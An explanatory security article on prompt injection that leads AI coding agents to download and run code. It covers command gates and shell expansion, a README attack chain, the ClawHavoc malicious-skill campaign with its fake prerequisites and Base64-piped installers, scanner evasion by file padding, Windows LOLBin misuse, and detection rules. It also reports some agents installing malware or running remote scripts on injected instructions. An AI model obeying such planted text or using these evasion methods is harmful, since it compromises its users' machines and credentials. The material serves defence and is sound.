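# Defending AI agents against remote code execution and download-and-run commands

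## How an AI agent comes to run code from the internet

A terminal agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that runs commands on a computer through the same text window programmers use. People use these agents mostly for software development. A user might type "set up this project and fix the failing test", and the agent reads the project's files, installs the software the project depends on, runs the tests and edits the code. Much of what it installs comes from the internet, and strangers wrote much of what it reads. An attacker who controls even a little of that text can try to get the agent to download and run a program.

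Remote code execution (RCE) means that an outsider gets code of their choosing to run on someone else's machine. On a web server, the attacker usually has to find and exploit a programming error. A terminal agent runs commands by design, so the attacker may only need to put a few sentences of plausible English in a file the agent reads.

### The model writes, the shell runs

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe an architecture that the well-known terminal agents share. A language model decides what to do. Ordinary software called a harness passes text to the model, receives its replies and operates a set of tools, one of which runs shell commands. A shell (Bash on most Linux machines, PowerShell on Windows) is the program that reads a line of text and starts the programs named in it.

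The model cannot run commands itself. It writes a command as text, such as `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The harness passes this text to a command gate, the part of the agent that allows each command, refuses it or refers it for review. If the command is approved, a shell runs it, the output goes back to the model as text, and the model proposes the next command. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) studied eight coding agents in November 2026 and found that all eight pass the approved text to a system shell.

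The shell runs with the user's permissions, so unless someone has set limits, a command can do anything the user can. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sorts the effects of an agent's tools into reading files, writing files and executing commands, and treats execution as the broadest because an unrestricted command can also reach the network, read secrets or install packages. A command also inherits the user's environment, which on a developer's machine often contains passwords for cloud services.

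Attackers get in through prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to how the model receives its input. The user's request, the project's files and any web pages all arrive as a single stream of tokens (the word fragments a model works on), with no structural boundary between instructions and other content. A successful injection in a chatbot produces bad text that the user can ignore, but in a terminal agent it produces a command.

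### Why nobody simply forbids it

Download-and-run means fetching code from the network and executing it, in one command or in several. Developers do this routinely, so forbidding it would also block ordinary development work.

*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, includes a tutorial for the programming language Rust. The first step downloads the official installer script and runs it in a shell through a pipe, which sends one program's output directly to another. The later steps build, run and test a small program. In the attack runs, the malicious text comes at the end of the tutorial, so a filter that blocked every download piped into a shell would block the legitimate installer before the agent reached the malicious text.

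Package managers, the programs that fetch the libraries a project needs, do the same thing less visibly. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) point out in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that `pip install`, the standard command for Python, can execute arbitrary code during installation, and that no mainstream package manager treats installation as security-sensitive. A package also brings others with it. Earlier research that they cite found that installing an average package from npm, the JavaScript registry, means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Running a project's tests also runs the project's code, along with any library the tests load.

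An attacker can also fetch or run code using legitimate programs already on the system, known as living-off-the-land binaries (LOLBins). Public catalogues list hundreds of them, according to *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its audits. Administrators and developers rely on many of these programs, so deleting them is rarely practical.

Whether an installation is good or bad depends on who controls the address and what the downloaded file contains, and the text of the command is not enough to determine either.

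### Refuse, allow or ask

The gate still has to decide based on that text, and it can refuse the command, allow it or escalate it. It always refuses commands that match a pattern on its denylist, and it allows those that match a pattern on its allowlist without asking. It escalates everything else to a person or to another judge, which in some products is a second language model. Asking a person is the weakest of these options in practice, because users approve about 93 percent of requests, according to a figure Chen and Lin cite.

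One command can match several rules, so the order in which the lists are checked matters. Deny rules take priority in Chen and Lin's general model and in actual products. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives the order as deny, then ask, then allow, and the first match applies even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every `aws` command (the control program for Amazon's cloud) but allows the harmless `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses `aws s3 ls`. Codex has no fixed order; according to OpenAI's *Rules* page, the strictest matching rule applies. Docker's *Permissions* page, which covers the company's own agent software, puts allow before ask. A command that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore stops for confirmation in Claude Code and Codex but runs under Docker's order, so rules copied unchanged from one product to another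 can become less strict.

Products also add checks around the three lists. Anthropic's kit for building agents runs six checks, starting with hooks (programs the developer supplies to inspect each request) and ending with a function that can ask the user to decide.

A gate is harder to manipulate than the model in one respect, because it is ordinary code. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces the rules, so instructions in a prompt or a project file can change what the model attempts but not the rules. Injected text can still get the model to write a different command that a denylist does not cover. Li counted 171 public advisories about bypasses of shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026.

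### What the shell changes after the check

Many of the ways past a gate start from a plain fact about shells. Before a shell runs a line, it rewrites it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables (names that stand for stored values) with their contents, turns wildcards into lists of file names, and runs nested commands so as to insert their output. This rewriting is shell expansion, and a harmless line is enough to show it:

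```
echo "$HOME"
```

A gate that checks the text of a command before it runs can approve the command without checking the values that the shell fills in later. For example, the line `echo $HOME` contains only the name of a program, `echo`, which prints whatever it receives, and a variable called `HOME`. When Bash runs the line, it replaces the variable with the path of the user's home folder, such as `/home/ana`, and passes that path to `echo`. On a colleague's machine, the same line prints a different path.

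A program that only prints text poses no risk. But a shell expands variables and nested commands anywhere in a line, so the options a program receives, and even which program starts, can depend on the state of the machine when the line runs. Li's formal definition of a gate reflects this. The checker splits the text into commands made of *unexpanded* words and applies its rules to those, then sends the original text to the shell, which parses it again. If the shell's interpretation differs from the checker's, the machine runs a different command from the one the checker approved.

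Vendors know about the problem and treat complex commands cautiously. OpenAI's Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard or a nested command, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as a single call to Bash, so a rule that allows one harmless command inside does not let the rest through. Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user when it cannot fully parse a command. It also asks before running certain programs with an unquoted wildcard, because the wildcard might expand into an option that deletes files. These measures mean more prompts for the user and do not remove the underlying limit. Anthropic tells users that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

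### The attacker

Research on command gates tends to assume one kind of attacker. This attacker controls what the agent reads and has no shell of their own on the machine. (With a shell they could run commands directly, and the gate would be beside the point.)

Chen and Lin also assume that the attacker knows all of the gate's rules and can make the model propose any command. Full knowledge of the rules is realistic, since many projects store them in the same repository as their code. The assumption about commands is deliberately pessimistic. It is used to test how well the gate works once the model has failed, so the results don't show how often models fail. Li goes a little further and lets the attacker plant files, links and scripts inside the project folder, while trusting the rest of the machine.

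### From a README to a running program

Suppose a developer finds a small open-source library and tells an agent to set it up. The first step in the library's README, its main page of instructions, is to run a setup script. The script installs some real dependencies, but it also downloads and runs a second script from a server that an attacker controls. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes a nearly identical test case, in which the README's script labels the remote download an optimization for the user's platform. The agent reads the README and proposes to run the setup script, and the gate allows it. The shell starts the script, the script contacts the server, and the attacker's program runs with the developer's permissions. A defence can act at six points along this route.

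The earliest is the text itself. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), which built a benchmark from 500 real README files in five programming languages, planted its instructions in the setup section because people are likely to carry out instructions there without hesitation. Attackers have good reason to do the same. *Authority Is Not a String* also lists other places where such text can enter: comments in source code, the output of earlier commands, skill files (reusable instructions for a particular kind of task) and AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that loads automatically when the agent starts work in a folder. Defenders can guard AGENTS.md files against tampering, as NVIDIA recommends, but they can hardly keep the README from an agent whose job is to follow it.

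The model may then detect that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested mid-2025 versions of two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They loaded a poisoned file of coding rules, gave the assistant a normal task and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 malicious instructions, the attacks succeeded between 41 and 84 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since. The Decoder reports that in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. Even a low success rate matters, because someone who publishes a poisoned file can reach many agents with it.

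Setup instructions are also a harder case than an obvious injection, because following them is the agent's task. Bagmar and Saraf gave nine combinations of model and harness ordinary-looking Python projects with a trap in the documentation. The agents caught crude misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but most of them installed packages without objection from an untrusted registry (a package download server) named in the README. When the suggestion to install something appeared in an error message, every combination refused every time. The agents seem to trust a project's documentation more than program output.

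The harness mattered as much as the model. Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted registry in all ten runs inside Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 inside GitHub's Copilot CLI. With a different model and a registry at a public web address, Copilot CLI caught the registry in all ten runs and Claude Code caught it in none. A model's score alone therefore predicts little about how an installed product will behave.

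The gate is the third point, and in this attack it receives little useful information. The command it checks only names a local script. The download happens inside that script, after the gate's decision, so the gate never checks it as a separate command. A gate can do better if it checks more than the command text. Bagmar and Saraf found that a fixed check of package names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap they had measured. But that check covers only packages, and a setup script can download anything.

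A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a process can read, write or connect to. It does not depend on recognizing the command. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the gate's permission rules operate inside the agent's software before a tool runs, whereas the sandbox restricts a shell command and every process that command starts. Those processes include the second script. UT Austin's teaching slides explain that permission rules determine when an agent must ask, while the sandbox determines what it can access. Trail of Bits advises developers to put the sandbox first. The attacker's program may still run inside the sandbox, and it can damage whatever the limits leave exposed.

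Egress control, which limits the addresses a process may contact, is a fifth chance to stop the attack. If the attacker's server is not on the permitted list, the second script never arrives. The control has to cover shell commands too. Anthropic warns that restricting the agent's built-in web-fetching tool does not prevent network access if shell commands can still reach any address. A useful list of permitted addresses will also normally include package registries and code-hosting sites, where attackers can publish their own code.

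Finally, endpoint monitoring software watches the processes on a machine and can stop one as it starts. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) recounts a case that the security firm Forever Security reported in October 2026. Someone had planted an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer, with instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. The firm says it stopped the agent before any of the code ran, but it could not establish how the file got there.

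## Scripts piped into a shell: the malicious ClawHub skills of 2026

Developers often download and run a script with a one-line command that pipes the output of a tool such as `curl` or `wget` into a shell. In early 2026, criminals put a disguised version of that command into hundreds of add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw.

### What each half of the line does

The program on the left of the pipe contacts a web address and prints whatever text comes back. The shell on the right treats the text it receives as a list of commands and runs them. It has no information about who wrote them. A harmless line works the same way:

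```
echo "date" | bash
```

Here `echo` prints the word `date`, Bash runs it as a command, and the terminal shows today's date. If a download tool replaces `echo`, whoever controls the server chooses the commands that Bash runs.

A script piped into a shell may never be saved as a file. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, points out that nobody gets a chance to read or verify the script before it runs. Afterwards, an investigator may find the command and the download address in the command history, but not the script itself.

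Opening the address later isn't a reliable check either, because the server can send one script to a web browser and another to a download tool, and its owner can change the script overnight. An encrypted connection protects the script from outsiders in transit, but the server's owner can still send anything. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security firm published a harmless-looking add-on that linked to an outside page. After the add-on passed every check, the firm replaced the content behind the link.

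Legitimate projects also publish commands that pipe a script into a shell, because they are convenient. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* advertises installation "with a single command" for software that runs OpenClaw agents under security restrictions. A copy of the instructions in Remote OpenClaw's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* shows that the command feeds a script from NVIDIA's website into Bash, and that the script also installs the JavaScript runtime Node.js if it is missing. A project that installs this way can fix its installer without changing the published instructions, and an attacker can change a malicious script in the same way.

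### The false prerequisite

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and can execute shell commands there. Users extend it with skills, which are folders built around a SKILL.md file containing instructions in ordinary language. Some skills also include scripts. Most users get their skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. According to The Hacker News, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there at the time of the attack.

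Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the response team of a Chinese security firm, dates the first malicious skill to January 27, 2026. On January 31, seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills. The security firm Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

The attackers chose subjects that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line program. The documentation looked professional and was 500 to 700 lines long, by Antiy CERT's estimate. In a "Prerequisites" section, the attackers claimed that the skill would not work unless users first installed a helper program, which was the malware.

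Windows users got a link to a ZIP archive on GitHub, along with the password to open it. The password kept automated scanners from checking its contents. The archive held a trojan that could record keystrokes and capture passwords and API keys (the codes that give programs access to paid services).

Mac users got a link to a text-sharing site with a line to paste into the Terminal. The line first displayed a reassuring installer address, then decoded a block of Base64 and piped the result into a shell. Base64 writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so "hello" becomes `aGVsbG8=`. Anyone can reverse it, but it hides the download command from a casual reader and from a filter that searches for the word `curl`. The decoded command fetched a script from the attackers' server, and that script fetched and started Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500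 to $1,000 a month. It steals cryptocurrency wallets, passwords from browsers and the Mac's keychain, and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined a "Yahoo Finance" skill from the ClawHub campaign and found that it contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged it. The malicious part was an instruction to download something from elsewhere.

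### Why the counts differ

Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 percent. It attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc. Other counts from the same year range from 49 to 1,184, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Antiy CERT examined ClawHub's entire history, including packages the marketplace had already removed. *Technical Report* (2026) includes only cases its researchers confirmed by hand, and counts republished copies separately. *ClawdPwned* assessed skills against a general list of risks for language models. OpenClaw examined the latest version of each public skill months later, after the cleanup.

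| Source | What it examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 1 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy CERT, February 5 | Packages in ClawHub's whole history | 1,184 |
| Koi, February 16 | More than 10,700 skills | 824 |
| *Technical Report* | Flagged skills in an older copy of ClawHub, confirmed by hand | 76 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 public skills | 49 "likely malicious" |
| OpenClaw, June | Latest versions of 67,453 skills | 206 |

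The larger totals also contain much repetition. A single account uploaded 677 of Antiy CERT's 1,184 packages. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3 percent used a fake prerequisite and that two accounts had published 81 percent of them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates from this collection, which left only 193 skills, and could confirm malicious intent in 148. Mass uploading was easy because each attempt required only one text file and an account older than a week (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026).

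None of these figures measures the number of victims. Antiy CERT found 14,285 downloads of 60 packages that were still online, but the attackers had inflated download counts to push their skills up the rankings, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*.

### Who ran the command

In much of the campaign, the user ran the malicious command. The skill instructions Koi published had the user open a page, copy a line and paste it into the Terminal, and Antiy CERT notes that the attack avoided triggering downloads through OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes the agent as a messenger in one "Yahoo Finance" skill. The agent reads the file and relays the installation instructions to its user, who may well trust them more because they come from their own assistant. The agent's command gate can't help here, because the agent never proposes a command.

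In other cases the agent could run the command itself. The security firm Trend Micro studied 39 skills, many of them also on Koi's list, that sent the agent to a web page for installation instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped. When OpenClaw used OpenAI's GPT-4o, it either installed the fake tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. The malware still needed a person to enter the Mac's password in a fake dialog box.

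A wider comparison, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), tested whether seven AI clients would download and run a remote script. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Continue refused. Cursor and Cline complied when explicitly told to, unless the address contained an obvious warning sign such as "attacker.com". Langflow attempted the download but reported that it could not complete it. The comparison dates from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced those in both tests, so the results are better evidence that products differ than of which ones are safe today.

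Two of the skills Koi found searched a prediction market, as advertised, but around line 180 of the working code, the attacker had inserted a call that piped a remote script into a shell during an ordinary search. The attack didn't need a person to paste anything or a model to propose a download. When Koi queried the server, it returned a command that opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. As in the README attack, the gate would inspect only the command that starts the local program.

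### What the marketplace changed

ClawHub's first response was a way for users to report skills, added by OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. The site automatically hides any skill with more than three separate reports. Maintainers also removed known malicious skills by hand.

Later in February, OpenClaw began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the contents change. If VirusTotal has no analysis for that hash, a language model reads the whole package and summarizes what it does. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw warned that the scans would miss some attacks, especially those written in plain language.

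Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them reused the ClawHavoc method of a false prerequisite, a text-sharing page and an encoded command almost unchanged, but with a new server and a different password stealer. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. In a third skill, the attacker had added 22 megabytes of filler to the file with the malicious command, and many scanners skip files that large. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

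In June, OpenClaw started running the check before publication and added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. An AI agent now gives each skill a verdict based on the results of three scanners and the publisher's history. The scanners rarely agree. SkillSpector flagged 48.7 percent of all skills and VirusTotal 7.7 percent, but among the 206 skills with a final verdict of malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8 percent and SkillSpector only 6.8 percent. These last two figures are weak evidence of the scanners' accuracy, because the agent had already seen their results when it gave its verdicts.

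In an independent test by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own rule-based scanner caught only 7.4 percent of malicious skills, though it never blocked a benign one. The best detector overall, which no marketplace was using, caught 93.0 percent and wrongly blocked 6.3 percent of benign skills. Other marketplaces also miss malicious skills. In November, Zahn reported in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a malicious copy of a popular skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three scans.

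### A hook that refuses the direct pipe

Some malicious skills will get past the marketplace, so a developer can add a check on the machine where the agent runs. In June 2026, Monperrus, of the CHAINS project at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, published such a check for Claude Code, a hook that runs before each shell command.

The hook takes the text of the proposed command, saves it to a temporary file and passes it to Semgrep, a tool that searches code by its structure. Semgrep parses the command into a tree showing which programs it starts and how pipes connect them. It then looks for this pattern:

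```
$FETCH ... | $SHELL
```

`$FETCH` must be `curl` or `wget`, and `$SHELL` must be one of ten names, including `bash`, `sh` and `zsh`. If the pattern matches, the hook blocks the command and returns a message telling the agent to download the script, inspect it and then run it. Semgrep compares the command's structure, so changing the options, address or line breaks doesn't affect the match, as it might in a plain text search.

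Monperrus tested the hook on seven commands. It blocked all five direct pipes and allowed both safe commands, one that saved a script to a file and one that printed "hello". This confirms that the rule works on the forms it was written for, but the test included no disguised commands. The rule also names only two fetch tools, not "all fetch tools" as Monperrus says.

The rule doesn't cover ClawHavoc's command for Macs, because a decoder fed the shell and the download tool's name appeared only after decoding. A parser can instead check whether a pipe ends in a shell, whatever program feeds it, but that rule would also refuse the harmless `date` example.

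Anyone installing the hook should also test how it fails. If Semgrep is missing, the script blocks every command, which the user will notice at once. If `jq`, the program that extracts the command text, is missing, the script receives an empty string and lets every command through without a warning.

### Saving first and running afterwards

The hook deliberately allows the agent to save a script with one command and run it with another. According to Monperrus, this leaves a visible file that the developer can open and the agent can read before deciding whether to continue. If nobody changes the file before it runs, the script they read is the script that runs, so the server cannot send one version to be read and another to be run.

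Monperrus is clear that this doesn't guarantee safety. The saved script is still untrusted code from the internet. An agent might also skip the inspection, since the hook doesn't check whether anyone has read the file. Even reading the script may not reveal much. ClawHavoc's second script did little more than download and start a compiled program, so a careful reader would have found an unfamiliar address but not known what the program did.

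### False alarms on honest installers

The KTH hook also blocks the official installers for Rust and NemoClaw. This causes little disruption, because the agent can save the script and carry on. But the agent can do the same with an attacker's script, so the hook offers limited protection.

False alarms do more harm when a scanner's verdict decides whether people can install something. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had led detectors to block benign skills, and 9 percent concerned installers or remote code. One detector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing software development kits, because someone could compromise the download source, which is true of nearly every installer. ClawHub marked *nvidia-nemoclaw*, a skill for installing NVIDIA's security software, as suspicious even though the components it required matched its stated purpose.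 The warning had some basis, however, because the skill's listing did not declare the API key it needed.

The problem is older than AI agents. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) searched the installation scripts of JavaScript packages for words such as `curl` and `wget` and for the names of password files. Of the 74 packages it found, 11 were malicious and 63 were benign.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If the best detector in Yang and colleagues' study performed equally well on the 67,453 skills that OpenClaw examined in June, and 206 of them were malicious, it would catch about 190 and block more than 4,000 legitimate skills. The actual numbers would differ because the study used a much less typical mix of skills, but a marketplace could hardly block that many without a person or a second check to review the results.

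### Checksums, signatures and pinned packages

A better approach is to verify the file itself. A checksum is a hash that a project publishes for its installer. After saving the script, the user computes the hash of their own copy and compares the two:

```
sha256sum install.sh
```

If the checksums differ, the file is not the one the project published. Monperrus considers comparing them a stronger control than only saving the file, but notes that projects rarely provide checksums and that an attacker who controls the page with the checksum can replace it. In ClawHavoc the attackers wrote all the instructions, so they could have included a correct checksum for their own malware. The comparison is useful only if the expected value comes from somewhere the attacker can't edit. A team can review an installer once, store its hash in the team's own records, and let the agent run only a matching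 copy.

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key, and the user's computer can check it without a separate checksum for each release. Signature checks would have helped against Atomic Stealer. Koi found that the program had no Apple developer certificate, and Trend Micro reports that macOS's security assessment rejected it. The malware could still run if the user chose to continue, so the check has to be able to block the program, not just warn the user. A valid signature identifies the signer but does not show that they are honest, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity.

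If a package manager offers the same software, an agent can install a pinned package, meaning one exact version, preferably with its hash recorded. Pinning protects against later changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. Users who had pinned the earlier version would not have received that code automatically, but pinning does not help if the pinned version is already malicious.

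A pin or a hash also covers only the files it was computed from. ClawHub's hash identifies the files in a skill but not the pages the skill links to. Unit 42 found that text-sharing pages let the early attackers replace their malware without changing the published skill. An installer that downloads more programs has the same weakness unless it verifies each one.

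## Windows system programs that fetch and run code: certutil and mshta

The KTH hook recognizes two download tools, `curl` and `wget`. Windows comes with several more, some of which don't look like download tools. Certutil manages digital certificates and mshta runs small desktop applications, but either can fetch a file from the web. Criminals and state-backed hackers have used these living-off-the-land binaries (LOLBins) for years. Linux and macOS have counterparts, including Unix utilities that start other programs.

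Companies with Windows networks have well-developed ways to detect this misuse. Most of these methods monitor the processes that start on a machine, so they can work even when an agent's command gate has approved a command or never checked it. Coding agents make detection harder because they sometimes use the same programs for legitimate work.

### What certutil and mshta are for

A digital certificate ties a website, a company or a person to a cryptographic key. According to Microsoft's *certutil* page, administrators and developers use the program to view and verify certificates and to back up the servers that issue them. It can also compute a file's checksum, as `sha256sum` does on Linux:

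```
certutil -hashfile installer.exe SHA256
```

Certutil can download files because checking a certificate sometimes requires fetching data, such as the issuer's current list of revoked certificates, but it can download other kinds of files too. It can also convert files to and from Base64, a common format for storing certificates.

LOLBAS's *Certutil.exe*, an entry in a public catalogue of Windows programs that attackers can misuse, covers both features and notes that either works from an ordinary user account. An attacker can download malware with one and use the other to decode a program disguised as text. MITRE's *certutil* (2017) is an entry in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that the US research organization keeps up to date. The entry names 14 hacking groups that have used certutil. Intruders used it to decode a ZIP archive during destructive attacks on Poland in 2025.

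Certutil doesn't run the files it downloads, so the attacker needs another command for that. Mshta can download and run code in a single command. It opens HTML Applications, which are built like web pages but run in their own window, outside the browser. Some companies still have internal tools written this way. Mshta accepts a local file, a script typed into the command itself, or a web address. If given an address, it downloads the page and runs its scripts.

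MITRE's *System Binary Proxy Execution* (2020) notes that mshta works outside the browser, so the browser's security settings don't apply to it. MITRE lists 30 groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that have used it.

### What a Microsoft signature proves

Microsoft signs most of the programs that come with Windows, and the signature shows that nobody has altered the file. *Survivalism*, a 2021 study of Windows malware by Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, explains that some security products therefore trust signed system programs or even exempt them by name.

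But Microsoft's signature covers only the program, not the command-line options or the file it downloads. The same genuine copy of certutil can download a list of revoked certificates or a password stealer. An allowlist in a command gate has the same weakness if it approves certutil by name.

Four other Windows programs come up often in the same discussions:

| Program | Normal purpose | Misuse | Sign to look for |
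|---|---|---|---|
| certutil | Managing certificates | Downloading files, decoding Base64 | A web address on the command line |
| mshta | Running HTML Applications | Running a script from the web | A connection to an outside address |
| regsvr32 | Registering software components | Loading a malicious component | A component from the web or a temporary folder |
| rundll32 | Calling a function in a DLL, a shared code library | Running an attacker's library | A library without the usual `.dll` ending |
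| bitsadmin | Managing background file transfers | Downloading files, arranging for code to run later | A transfer from an unfamiliar address |
| PowerShell | Automating administration | Downloading and running scripts | Encoded or scrambled commands |

None of these signs is proof, but some are much stronger than others. GreyEnergy, malware that Barr-Smith and colleagues link to attacks on Ukraine's power grid, used rundll32 to load a library whose name ended in `.db`, which legitimate software has little reason to do. A web address in a certutil command is more ambiguous.

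### How common the technique was in Windows malware

Barr-Smith and colleagues collected almost 32 million samples in nine datasets. For about half of them, they obtained reports from VirusTotal, which runs files in an isolated environment and records the processes they start. They searched the reports for LOLBins and worked out the purpose of each command from its options. They also removed false traces, such as 64,385 runs of one Windows program that happened only because of the test environment.

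On average, 9.41 percent of ordinary malware used at least one LOLBin. The figure was 26.26 percent for malware from advanced groups, many of them state-backed, and 2.05 percent for a comparison set of harmless software.

These figures include malware that used a system program to change a setting, stop another program or wait a few seconds, so they don't measure how much malware downloads code this way. Certutil isn't among the 24 most used programs the study lists. Mshta is on the list, with 0.6 to 10.7 percent of the recorded uses, depending on the dataset. But the method missed malware that stays inactive when it recognizes a test environment, and intruders who type commands by hand.

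The researchers also tested ten popular antivirus products on fully updated Windows 10 machines. They used six system programs, including mshta but not certutil, to open a reverse shell. The products detected 4 of the 60 attempts. The researchers reported the details to the vendors and repeated the test nine months later, when the products detected 25 of the same 60. They then changed the malicious code but not the system program's command line, and 19 of the 25 blocked attacks worked again. Many of the products apparently detected the researchers' code rather than the misuse of the system program.

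Some vendors replied that stricter rules would cause too many false alarms. The study's data gives this some support, since running other code through a system program was the most common use of LOLBins in both harmless software and malware.

The malware and the antivirus results are both several years old, so neither rate describes Windows today. But attackers still use these programs. In April 2026, Microsoft cited mshta's role in ClickFix campaigns, in which a web page persuades people to paste a malicious command, much as the ClawHavoc skills did.

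### What a process log records

Windows can record each process start as event 4688 in its security log, and MITRE's *Detecting Mshta-based Proxy Execution via Suspicious HTA or Script Invocation* (2025) uses this event. Each entry lists the program, the user account and the parent process (the program that started it). It includes the full command line only if an administrator has turned that setting on. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, and commercial endpoint products record more.

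Unlike a command gate, a process log records the command line after shell expansion. It also records processes that no gate checked, such as certutil started by a README's setup script.

The main disadvantage of rules that search logs is that they raise an alert after the process has started, so a small download may be over before anyone reads the alert. Endpoint products can apply similar rules as a process starts, and can stop it.

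### A certutil rule, line by line

Roth, Ribeiro and Bencherchali (2023), in *Suspicious Download Via Certutil.EXE*, published a rule for certutil downloads, most recently revised in December 2025. They wrote it in Sigma, an open format that software can translate into the query language of different log systems. The rule applies to Windows process-creation logs and has three tests. The first identifies the program:

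```
- Image|endswith: '\certutil.exe'
- OriginalFileName: 'CertUtil.exe'
```

Either line is enough for a match. `Image` is the path of the program that started. `OriginalFileName` is the name Microsoft stored inside the file, which stays the same if someone renames a copy of the program. Sysmon records this second name but event 4688 doesn't, so a company that relies on event 4688 alone loses the protection against renamed copies.

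The next test looks for an option that can download a file:

```
CommandLine|contains:
  - 'urlcache '
  - 'verifyctl '
  - 'URL '
```

Again, one match is enough, and Sigma ignores case. Without the space after each word, `URL` would also match `urlfetch`, an option that administrators use to check certificates.

The last test requires a web address:

```
CommandLine|contains: 'http'
```

This also matches `https`. A final line, `condition: all of selection_*`, means that the rule raises an alert only if all three tests succeed.

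The checksum command shown earlier passes the program test but fails the other two, so it causes no alert. The same is true of a command that Microsoft recommends for checking whether a certificate is valid:

```
certutil -f -urlfetch -verify mycertificatefile.cer
```

This command can contact the internet, but it takes the addresses from the certificate, so none appears on the command line.

Roth and colleagues rate the alert as medium severity and describe its false positives as "Unknown". But the rule would flag some legitimate uses of certutil, such as an administrator checking whether a revocation list is available at a web address, or someone downloading an ordinary installer. It misses downloads where the web address isn't visible on the command line. It also doesn't cover Base64 decoding, the certutil feature used in the attacks on Poland, so a company needs another rule to detect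 that.

### Evidence beyond the command line

An alert from this rule means only that certutil probably downloaded something. Where it saved the file is a useful clue. MITRE's *CertUtil Download With URLCache and Split Arguments* (2021) describes connections to public addresses as only somewhat unusual for certutil, but writing to folders that every user can change as uncommon. It recommends keeping a copy of the downloaded file and checking the server's reputation.

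A good reputation doesn't settle the matter, since ClawHavoc's Windows malware came from GitHub.

The parent process can be more informative. Splunk, which sells log-search software, tells people investigating mshta alerts to check whether an Office application or another LOLBin started mshta. There are few legitimate reasons for a Word document to start mshta. If the parent is a terminal window, an administrator may have typed the command.

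For mshta, MITRE recommends looking for cases where the program starts with a script or an address on its command line, and then a new file, a network connection or another process appears. The security firm Red Canary also suggests checking the file's extension, because HTML Applications normally end in `.hta`, but attackers often use mshta to run files ending in `.bat` or `.rtf`.

Defenders can also inspect the script itself. The Windows Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) lets a program that runs scripts send each one to the antivirus product before running it. The product often scans the decoded script, so Base64 and similar disguises are less useful. Because AMSI scans scripts, it is better suited to mshta and PowerShell than to certutil, which can download a compiled program that contains no script.

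### Blocking the programs

Someone has to sort through the alerts that detection rules produce, so many companies also try to prevent the misuse. Under application control, Windows runs only the programs that a policy approves. A policy that approves everything signed by Microsoft also approves the LOLBins, so Microsoft publishes a list of programs to block. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reproduces Microsoft's advice to block them unless an organization specifically needs them.

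The 2022 list, which iGuRu also reprinted, includes mshta but not certutil, probably because it covers programs that can get code past the policy. Certutil can download an unapproved program, but the policy still stops that program from running.

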